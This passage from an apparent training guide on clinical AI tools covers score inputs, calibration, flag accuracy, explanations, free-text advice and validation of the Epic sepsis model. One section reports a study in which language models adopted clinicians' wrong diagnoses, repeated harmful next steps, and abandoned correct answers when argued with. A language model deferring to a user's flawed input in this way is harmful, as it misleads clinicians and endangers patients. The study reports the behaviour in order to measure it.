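### Scores computed from the patient record

Deterioration and sepsis scores rely on data that staff enter. A nurse measures a patient's breathing rate, and someone later types it into the record. The tool uses the newest recorded value at its next calculation, so the score is based on a chart that may be hours out of date.

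When a value is missing, the tool may carry the last value forward, fill in a typical one or show no score, depending on its design. The first two produce a score that looks the same as one based on complete data. Showing no score is more annoying but safer, because the user can see that something is wrong. Staff should know which of these their tool does, especially for laboratory tests that many patients never have.

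In this invented example, a score runs from 0 to 100, updates every 15 minutes from the latest charted values and raises a flag at 60. A nurse measures a patient's vital signs at 14:00, finds fast breathing and a racing pulse, writes them on paper and is called away to another bed. The nurse enters them in the chart at 16:00.

| Time | Event | Newest vital signs in the record | Score on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
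| 10:00 | Nurse measures and charts normal vital signs | 10:00 | 24 |
| 14:00 | Nurse finds abnormal vital signs and notes them on paper | 10:00 | 24 |
| 15:00 | Doctor looks through the ward's scores | 10:00 | 24 |
| 16:00 | Nurse enters the 14:00 readings | 14:00 | 24 |
| 16:15 | Tool recalculates and raises a flag | 14:00 | 67 |

At 15:00 the doctor sees a reassuring 24, perhaps with a label showing that the tool calculated it a minute ago. The calculation is new but the vital signs are five hours old. The flag, when it comes, is more than two hours late and describes how the patient was at 14:00. The people involved need to know different things:

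- The nurse should know that the score changes only after someone enters the readings, and that alarming readings are a reason to call for help at once, whatever the screen shows. The nurse should also enter the time of measurement, because a default of 16:00 would make old readings look current.
- A healthcare assistant who takes readings needs to know the same, even without access to the score.
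- The doctor should check the time of the newest vital signs, not the time of the calculation.
- The rapid response team should measure everything again on arrival, since the patient may have changed in either direction.
- The clinical lead should know how late charting usually runs on each ward, which silent running can reveal, and what the tool does with old values.

The clinical lead also has to check which times the hospital uses when it tests the tool on past records. A test based on when measurements were taken would show a flag at about 14:00, although nobody could have seen one until 16:15.

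Late charting hides a patient's deterioration from the tool, while orders can raise the score even when the patient's condition has not changed. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and an antibiotic. In the training records, patients with those orders often turned out to have sepsis, so the score rises if the tool uses orders as an input. A colleague may take the higher score as independent support for the diagnosis, when it partly reflects the first doctor's suspicion.

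A patient whom nobody suspects has no such orders and gets a lower score, even though an alert would be most useful for that patient. A department should ask the maker whether orders, or just the fact that someone requested a test, affect the score. If they do, staff should look at the score from before the order. A low score is a poor reason to cancel a test that a doctor wanted for other reasons.

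What staff write down also affects future tools. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people involved in clinical care about using AI to check the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. They found that the way staff documented their work affected how developers could prepare and label the data.

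### Language models and the clinician's own opinion

A clinician's stated diagnosis can influence a language model much as an order influences a risk score. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, some at several settings for how much the model reasons before answering, for a total of 21 configurations.

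Each configuration received every case in three versions. The first contained only the description of the patient. The second added an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's suggested next steps. In the third, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest. They ran each version 20 times. When a version included a clinician's opinion, they instructed the model not to mimic it and to analyse the case independently.

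The models' answers still moved toward the clinician's diagnoses. The share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 66% to 94% when the models saw the list. When GPT-4o saw notes that 28 real clinicians had written about six other cases, the share rose from 8% to 79%.

When the input included the expert's opinion, the right diagnosis appeared in the answer more often in all 21 configurations, by 20 percentage points on average. Some of this gain was probably copying, because the expert's opinion included the right diagnosis. With flawed input, the right diagnosis appeared less often, by 5 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The size of the fall varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially none.

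The poor next steps are more worrying. Clinicians rated how much harm each could do, and the researchers counted how many of them the models repeated. These are averages across the 21 configurations:

| Worst likely harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 22% |
| Moderate | 55% | 23% |
| Severe | 41% | 10% |
| Death | 32% | 5% |

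The middle column overstates the danger of a single consultation, because it counts a step that turned up even once in 20 attempts. It also includes steps the model might have suggested unprompted. Even so, a doctor who proposes a dangerous test and then finds it in the model's plan could easily mistake the repetition for a second opinion.

Arguing with a model does not reliably show who is right. GPT-4o switched from a correct diagnosis in 97% of runs when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, and from a wrong diagnosis in every run when the clinician argued for the right one. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on gave up a correct diagnosis in about 6% of runs, but it accepted a valid correction in only about 27%.

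The wording also mattered, but its effect differed between models. When the wrong diagnosis was given with reasons rather than as a bare assertion, GPT-5 without reasoning adopted it more often (46% of runs, against 17%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted it less often (43%, against 74%).

Lopez and colleagues conclude that training should teach users of a model that tends to agree with them to get its opinion before giving their own. Users of a model that tends to keep its answer when corrected should learn to treat that answer as a separate second opinion and not try to debate it.

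Clinicians can also admit doubt in their notes. When researchers added a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes for three models, it recovered the correct diagnoses lost to flawed input and kept the benefit of expert input. It also made the models much less likely to consistently repeat mildly or moderately harmful steps, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous ones.

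The study did not test whether clinicians would follow this advice or whether patients would benefit. The clinician arguments it used were short and polished, unlike many real notes, and newer models have replaced those it tested. A department should use the study to decide what to check in its own tool, rather than teach clinicians its percentages.

With some tools, staff can't ask the model before recording their own diagnosis. AI Consult uses GPT-4o, the model that flawed input affected most, and receives the clinical officer's diagnosis along with the notes. It checks the officer's work instead of producing its own list of diagnoses, so the results may not apply to it. But if an officer settles on malaria and leaves out a stiff neck that doesn't fit, the notes will lack the detail most likely to prompt a warning. Officers using such a tool should record the findings that count against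 their diagnosis as carefully as those that support it, while the patient is still in the room.

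## Outputs: what a score, a mark or a written suggestion means

Staff can easily misread a tool's output even when its inputs are complete and recent. Transpara, the mammography software, bases its low, intermediate and elevated ratings on a raw score of up to 98. A score of 80 means a far lower chance of cancer than the 80% a radiologist might reasonably assume. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up of 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, an American university hospital. Among women with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy marker, cancer was present in only 13.6% of the examinations that scored 75 or more.

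| Output | What it means | What it leaves open | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag or no flag | The score was above or below the threshold | How far above or below, and how likely illness is | No flag means all clear |
| Probability | The model's estimate that the patient has the condition | Whether such estimates are accurate at this hospital | 0.3 always means a 30% risk |
| Rank or category | The case scored higher or lower than others | How many patients at that rank are ill | The top rank means probably ill |
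| Box or heat map | This region looked suspicious or influenced the result | What the abnormality is | Unmarked areas are normal |
| Free text | The model produced these words from its input | Whether each statement is true | Well-written advice is sound advice |

A low rating from Transpara meant that cancer was unlikely but did not rule it out. Of the 14,984 examinations it rated low, 17 contained cancer, or about one in 880. Radiologists found nine of these cancers at screening, and the other eight were found within the following year.

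The marks, at most two on each view, need similar caution. Transpara rated 188 of the 205 examinations with cancer as intermediate or elevated, but it marked the cancer in only 175 of them. In the other 13, a radiologist who looked at the marked spot, found it harmless and moved on could have missed a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

The same category name can also mean different things at different sites. "Elevated" covers about a tenth of examinations in the version described in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, but it covered 3.8% at Johns Hopkins. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is a score enough?* that scales differ between products and that an update can change what a score means on the same product. They add that about 8% of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness, which matters if a tool shows severity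 by colour alone.

### Calibration

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the condition occurs. Out of every 100 patients given a probability of 0.3, about 30 should have the condition. Suppose a hospital looks back at 200 patients who scored 0.3 and finds that 24 had the condition. For those patients, a score of 0.3 meant a risk of 12%.

An uncalibrated tool may still be good at discrimination, which is separating ill patients from well ones. Halving every score, for example, would keep the patients in the same order, but the probabilities would be wrong. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* notes that most tests of radiology AI measure discrimination and ignore calibration, so a good test result does not mean a score can be read as a percentage. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a hypothetical tool that looks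 for lymphoma in dogs, where a vet might mistake an output of 0.8 for an 80% chance of cancer. It recommends showing a calibrated probability next to the original output.

Transpara's maker does not present the raw score as a probability, but it does publish how many cancers to expect in each category. Ambinder and colleagues compared these figures with what radiologists found:

| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | Low | Intermediate | Elevated |
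|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's expectation | 0.25 | 4 | 167 |
| No earlier surgery or biopsy marker | 0.6 | 10.4 | 136 |
| Earlier breast surgery | 0.7 | 8.1 | 48.5 |
| Biopsy marker only | 0.8 | 5.8 | 49.4 |

The categories were in the right order in every group, so the tool still separated higher from lower risk. But about one in seven women with an elevated rating had cancer in the first group, compared with only about one in 20 among those who had had surgery or a biopsy marker. The smaller groups had few cancers, so their exact rates are uncertain. Radiologists should still learn the difference, because the screen shows the same word for all three groups.

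Bernstein and colleagues propose showing two error rates with every score, calculated from the hospital's own past cases. The false discovery rate is the share of patients at or above that score who don't have the disease, and the false omission rate is the share below it who do. In their example, a mammography score of 0.2 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%. Showing these rates would stop clinicians from reading 0.2 as a 20% risk, but some could read it as a 2% risk instead. The risk at exactly 0.2 is probably lower than that, because the 2% who have cancer include women with much higher scores. Bernstein and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and describe an experiment that could test it.

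### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, can differ greatly between wards that use the same tool. If a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% checks 1,000 patients, 2% of whom are ill, it flags 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 well ones. Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14%, are correct.

If 20% of the patients are ill, the same tool flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 well ones. Now 160 of the 240 flags are right, or 67%. The middle row of this table is the imaginary sepsis ward from earlier:

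| Ill patients per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Ill patients missed | Risk of illness without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 | 1 in 222 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 | 1 in 87 |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 | 1 in 19 |

The last column shows that the meaning of no flag also depends on how common the illness is. Where it is rare, an unflagged patient is very unlikely to be ill, mainly because most patients are well. Where a fifth of patients are ill, one in 19 unflagged patients has the condition, which is far too many to rely on the tool alone when sending patients home.

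A nurse who moves from intensive care to a general ward, where fewer patients have the condition an alert detects, may find that the same alert is wrong much more often, even though the software hasn't changed. Practice sessions that include far more ill patients than the ward does can also make an alert seem more reliable than it is. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, warns that sensitivity and specificity often fail to convey how a tool performs in practice, especially when the condition is rare. Trainers can avoid much of this confusion by teaching counts for their own department, such as "about one in seven flags here is correct."

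The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, but sometimes they differ. At Johns Hopkins, cancer was about equally common in all three groups of women. Elevated ratings were right less often for women who had had surgery or a biopsy because the tool falsely flagged about 6% of those without cancer, instead of 2.7%. Adjusting for how common cancer was would not have revealed this, so the hospital had to count the errors in each group.

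### Moving the threshold

A department that used Transpara to raise flags could set the threshold at "elevated" or include "intermediate" as well. These are the results of both choices for the 19,287 women at Johns Hopkins with no earlier surgery or biopsy marker, 164 of whom had cancer:

| Examinations flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers not flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
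|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated only | 81 | 83 | 514 | 13.6% |
| Intermediate and elevated | 151 | 13 | 6,812 | 2.2% |

At the lower threshold, the tool flags 70 more cancers and raises 6,298 more false alarms, or 90 for each extra cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what staff do about a flag. It may be if a radiologist only takes a second look at the image, but if every flag meant calling a woman back for more tests, the programme would recall more than a third of healthy women.

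The clinical lead should therefore choose the threshold and the response together, and users should know why they were chosen. Otherwise, as Bernstein and colleagues point out, each radiologist is likely to set their own rule, with one ordering a biopsy at a score of 2 and another waiting for a 3.

### What an on-screen explanation can show

Many tools also display an explanation of their output. Image tools usually show a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the result. Tools that use the patient record may list the facts that raised the score.

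Such a list can expose a poor reason for a prediction. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. A doctor who saw this on the list would know to discount the score of a patient whose priest visits every week. But the list shows only what tends to accompany death in the training records, and *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes. A doctor could more easily make that mistake with an abnormal blood result than with a priest's visit.

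Heat maps are less specific. A bright patch over the lower right lung doesn't show whether the model responded to pneumonia, an old scar or a fold of skin. The confidence figure beside the map doesn't show this either. One developer interviewed in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) cautioned that a high figure does not guarantee that the map highlights the right place.

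*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. In 2022 and early 2023, the researchers randomised 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions with or without heat maps as explanations. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Each was to assess two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

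Working alone, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. In one shown by Michigan Engineering, the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. With the heat maps, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval extends to a recovery of 7 points, but even then clinicians would do worse than with no model.

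*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies published from 2019 to 2025. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the tool was wrong, and two found a benefit. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heat maps brought them to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain, and when the maps led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

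Of the two studies that found a safety benefit, one showed clinicians similar past cases and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Neither relied on highlighting. The studies had only 16 and 10 participants, so they are weak support for buying a product, but both designs made the clinician compare alternatives.

Written explanations have a similar limitation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations improved people's use of AI advice by 2 to 4 percentage points overall, but the researchers found no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

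Training should teach staff to use a heat map to decide where to look. If the map highlights something irrelevant, staff have a good reason to distrust the output, but they still have to judge what is there when it highlights the right place.

### Free text

A written suggestion may contain half a dozen claims, and a language model can make all of them sound equally certain. Staff need to know which claims to check and where to check them. Suppose a tool writes: "Likely urinary infection. Kidney function is normal and she has no allergies. Give nitrofurantoin for five days, as the national guideline recommends."

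| Claim | Where to check it | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Likely urinary infection | The patient and the urine test | The symptoms fit something else |
| Normal kidney function | Latest blood result, including its date | The result is a year old |
| No allergies | Allergy list, and the patient | Nobody has filled in the list |
| Drug and duration | The hospital's prescribing guide | The drug is unsuitable for this patient |
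| Guideline support | The guideline passage itself | It comes from another country or covers other patients |

The suggestion also leaves out whether the patient is pregnant. Staff cannot find an omission like this by checking the sentences that are there, so they also need their own list of what good advice on the problem should include.

Some tools attach sources to their answers, which makes checking easier but can mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then with a language model that cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer before choosing their final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

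The citations gave some indication of whether the model was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians rating them thought at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. Physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a passage supported it.

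These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers seemed well supported, as they could have done by planting errors. Still, the result suggests teaching staff to look for the sentence that supports a claim and, if there isn't one, to treat the claim as unsupported. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

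A model's rating of its own confidence may not show whether its answer is right. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three models, all now superseded, on finding fractures in children's wrist X-rays and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a rating of 90 for 99.4% of the images, and GPT-4o's ratings were higher on average when it was wrong than when it was right. Newer models may do better, but a department should test its own model's ratings before letting staff rely on them.

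### From output to action

Staff who understand an output perfectly may still not know what to do about it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* argues that a tool isn't ready for practice if no one can explain what should happen differently when its output appears. "Predicts deterioration" is not enough, because staff need to know whether to reassess the patient, call for help or order a test. Training has to settle these matters before go-live. For a deterioration flag, a ward might adopt rules like these, which are invented:

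| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who responds | The patient's nurse, or the nurse in charge if that nurse is busy |
| How fast | New vital signs within 15 minutes, and a doctor within 30 if they are abnormal |
| If nobody responds | After 15 minutes the alert goes to the rapid response team |
| If the nurse is worried but there is no flag | The nurse calls the team anyway |
| If the doctor disagrees with the flag | The doctor examines the patient before dismissing it |
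| What to record | The new vital signs, the decision and a one-line reason |

The ward must have enough staff to follow its rules. If 2% of patients are ill, the tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 114 flags per 1,000 patients. If the first response to each flag takes ten minutes, nurses need 19 hours to respond to them all, and they find 16 ill patients. If the ward can't spare the time, it should raise the threshold or simplify the response before the tool goes live, because otherwise nurses will decide for themselves which flags to ignore.

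Clinicians need a rule for what to do when the tool disagrees with them, because without one they react in opposite ways. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations in which British doctors used a mock AI tool to help decide whether to start insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. Several lost confidence when the tool disagreed with them. "It made me second guess myself quite a lot," one said. By contrast, most of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) would disregard an AI system completely if it disagreed with them, partly because they feared being held liable.

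Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to state explicitly that clinicians have no duty to defer to a tool. They also recommend that, until the UK reforms its product liability law, tools supply only information, such as the risk of a complication, and leave out recommendations. The doctors generally preferred tools that only supplied information, but one found disagreeing with a tool unpleasant even when it made no recommendation.

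Looking again is a better rule than either deferring to the tool or dismissing it. The Thai radiologists interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong said they read a chest X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then return to the image to check any differences. At the bedside, looking again means re-examining the patient and checking whether the tool and the clinician had the same information.

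If the disagreement remains, the department has to decide whether one clinician may settle it. At Johns Hopkins the radiologist decided alone, with no formal arbitration. A department could require a second reader whenever a radiologist wanted to dismiss an elevated rating. At Johns Hopkins that rule would have affected at most 922 examinations in seven months. Extending it to intermediate ratings would have raised that maximum to 9,443 examinations, which few departments could manage.

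One physician told Mansi and Riedl of a fear that a lawyer could later use a documented rejection of the AI's advice in a lawsuit. Before go-live, the hospital's lawyers should advise on how to record disagreements. Whatever they advise, a clinical reason is more useful to the next clinician than a box marked "AI rejected." From the note "Marked area is a surgical scar, unchanged since 2023," the next radiologist can see why a colleague rejected the AI's mark and what to compare.

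Staff also need a quick way, separate from the patient's notes, to report recurring errors. The Thai radiologists wanted this because the software kept raising false alarms over nipple shadows and heart monitor leads, which they recognised at once.

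## Evaluation: how the tool was tested and what staff can conclude

Every figure that trainers give staff about a tool, such as the share of its flags that are correct, comes from a test on particular patients. Staff do not need to know how to run such a test, but they should know who supplied the ground truth, which patients and equipment the test covered, how the tool did on subgroups and hard cases, and whether anyone has tested it at their own site.

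**Ground truth.** No single laboratory test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a definition to the records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes from the same company as the deterioration index. They counted a patient as having sepsis if an organ was failing around the time clinicians suspected an infection, meaning that clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis was therefore counted as not having it, and a flag for that patient was counted as a false alarm. The results show how often the tool anticipates sepsis that clinicians eventually treat, but not how often it finds sepsis that they miss.

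**Patients and equipment.** A tool can be accurate for one group of patients and misleading for another. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished curative treatment. When researchers used it to choose a first treatment, its recommendations were inadequate. Accuracy can also depend on equipment, which is why the authorisation of IDx-DR, the eye test, covered only one camera.

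**Subgroups and care settings.** Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no large differences in performance beyond those expected from each group's sepsis rate. But they did not analyze emergency departments, wards and intensive care units separately. The model did better at hospitals where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and infections that patients catch in hospital are probably harder to predict. Ward nurses therefore cannot assume that the hospital's overall figure applies on their ward.

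Subgroup results are also often based on few patients. If a tool catches 8 of 10 sepsis cases among patients on dialysis, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere between about 49% and 94%.

### What each kind of test allows staff to conclude

| Test | What staff may conclude | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own test | The tool can work on patients and equipment like those in the test | How it does elsewhere |
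| Tests at other sites | How much the results vary from place to place | Where this hospital falls in that range |
| Silent running here | How many flags to expect, and how many will be right | What staff will do when they see the flags |
| Measured effect on care | Whether care or health improved where the study took place | Whether other staff with other training would get the same result |

The other tests are still needed after a good result in one row. A randomised trial in another country may show that a tool can help patients, but a nurse in Ohio can't use that trial to work out how many of tonight's alerts will be false.

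A hospital can answer the nurse's question by running the tool silently, but this takes time. If 2% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs about 2,500 patients to see 50 cases. If the tool flags 40 of the 50, its sensitivity at that hospital is probably between 67% and 89%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious failure, but not to choose between two good products.

Hiding the output also keeps alerts from influencing the diagnoses used to judge them. In the 2026 study, clinicians could see the new model's alerts, so an alert may have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders could then have helped the patient meet the definition of sepsis, making the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended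 on the alerts, so only the old version ran in the background.

An accurate tool does not necessarily improve care. In the Penda trial, most red alerts were sound, but patients did not clearly benefit. A trial like that tests the tool, the staff and their training together, so the software may not be the reason for the lack of a clear benefit.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1. The measure does not depend on an alert threshold, so staff cannot use it to tell how many cases an alert will catch. Hospital Pharmacy Europe misreported the company's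 figures as the share of sepsis cases the model could identify, a mistake staff could easily make too.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The area under the curve was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the counts were as follows:

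| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or more | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff could conclude very little from the absence of a flag, since about one in 18 unflagged patients had sepsis, compared with one in 15 of all patients. Clinicians were already treating most of the sepsis cases it flagged. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

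Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers called this "imprecise" but accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the infection.

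The model's accuracy also depended on the patients. The first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests. The lowest result was worse than guessing, and the highest matched the top of Epic's range. Neither Michigan's result nor Epic's can be taken as the model's true accuracy, and another hospital could not have known in advance which one its own result would resemble.

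Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients before go-live. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, but more than 100 were still using the first version. Staff who look up "the Epic sepsis model" therefore need to know which version their hospital uses.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had made the local adjustment. It beat the first version at every site. For comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test:

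| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients in the test with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged in advance | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

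If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The tool had the highest area under the curve at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, but its flags were right less often there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The bottom two rows concern patients who were left out of the analysis. Epic advises against relying on a score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. The last row, calculated from the others, includes them again, which lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%. An emergency nurse needs to know about these patients more than about the area under the curve, because a newly arrived patient without a blood count has no reliable score.

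The table counts each visit once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts for the same patient. Only one in 24 to one in 69 scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis began. Trainers who tell a nurse the 13% to 26% figure should explain that it refers to patients flagged at any time during a visit. A nurse who expects a quarter of all alerts to signal imminent sepsis will soon stop trusting the tool. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

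The study did not measure whether the second version saves lives. It also can't show how the model performs without local adjustment, so a hospital that skips that adjustment has no good reason to expect the same results.

### A rule that pathologists could use

Even accurate local figures may not help a clinician decide about the next patient. The Google researchers who had interviewed pathologists about a prostate cancer tool in 2019 learned this when they wrote its training materials, as Cai and colleagues describe in their 2021 case study.

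The tool marks cancer on images of biopsy tissue and assigns a grade group, which is higher for more aggressive cancers. The team began with standard measures such as precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). Pathologists did not know how to use them, partly because they did not know their own figures. If a tool grades 80% of a certain kind of biopsy correctly, a pathologist who gets 60% right should usually follow its grade, but one who gets 95% right usually should not.

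The engineers compared the tool with general pathologists and found that one of its main advantages was in telling grade group 1 from grade group 2. Pathologists tended to grade some group 1 cancers too high. This can matter to the patient, because doctors often monitor a group 1 cancer instead of treating it.

Accuracy figures for each grade were still not enough for pathologists. The figures are broken down by the true grade, which a pathologist looking at a new biopsy doesn't know. Pathologists start from their own impression, so they wanted to know how likely they were to be grading too high if they thought a case was group 2, and how likely the tool was to make the same mistake.

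The team therefore wrote a rule for pathologists who are unsure between groups 1 and 2. If the tool suggests group 1, they should consider that suggestion carefully, because they may be about to grade the cancer too high. They can apply the rule without remembering any percentages, but it doesn't cover cases where they lean towards group 1 and the tool suggests group 2.

At first, the team could not answer some of the pathologists' questions. The pathologists asked how well the tool did on crushed tissue and on growth patterns they found difficult, but the experts who labelled the images had recorded only the grade. More detailed labels were expensive, and the team added them only when the model stopped improving and the engineers needed to find its errors. No one had kept a list of the tool's strangest mistakes, such as calling half of a gland cancerous and the other half healthy, so the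 team had to collect them from individual engineers. A hospital that asks a maker for results on hard cases may also find that the maker has none, and it should tell its staff if so.

The questions also led the team to adjust the model to miss less cancer. Pathologists minded missed tumours far more than false alarms, because they could check any area the tool marked but might never look closely at the rest.

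Twenty pathologists then read the finished slide deck and graded biopsies with and without the tool. During the eight-week study, they received a short weekly reminder of the training. Seventeen later answered questions about the training, and many considered the rule the most valuable part. Many also thought it was important that specialists in urological pathology had supplied the ground truth. One said that without knowing this, "I may have been more apt to ignore the model."

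When asked what they remembered, nine of the 17 brought up the rule and eight did not. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule (9) | 78% | 71% |
| Did not mention it (8) | 72% | 69% |

The six-point difference with the tool was statistically significant, but the two-point difference without it was not. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the nine were just better pathologists.

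The comparison does not show that the rule caused the difference, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone received the rule, so the study had no control group. The nine may have read all the materials more carefully or paid more attention to the tool's suggestions, and either habit could have improved both their memory and their grading. The cause could also run the other way, since a pathologist the rule had helped several times would be more likely to remember it. The researchers thought of the comparison after the study, and with 17 people, a few unusual participants could have produced much of the result.

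If the rule worked, most of the gain should come from cases on the border between groups 1 and 2. The case study gives only overall accuracy, so readers can't check this. A better test would be to randomly assign pathologists to training with or without the rule.

The case study is good evidence that pathologists can use a rule when they can't use a table of results. It also suggests that slides are a poor way to teach such a rule. Nearly half of the respondents did not mention the rule despite weekly reminders, and one respondent found the material hard to absorb "without seeing how the assistant tools are actually used."

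### One-page summaries

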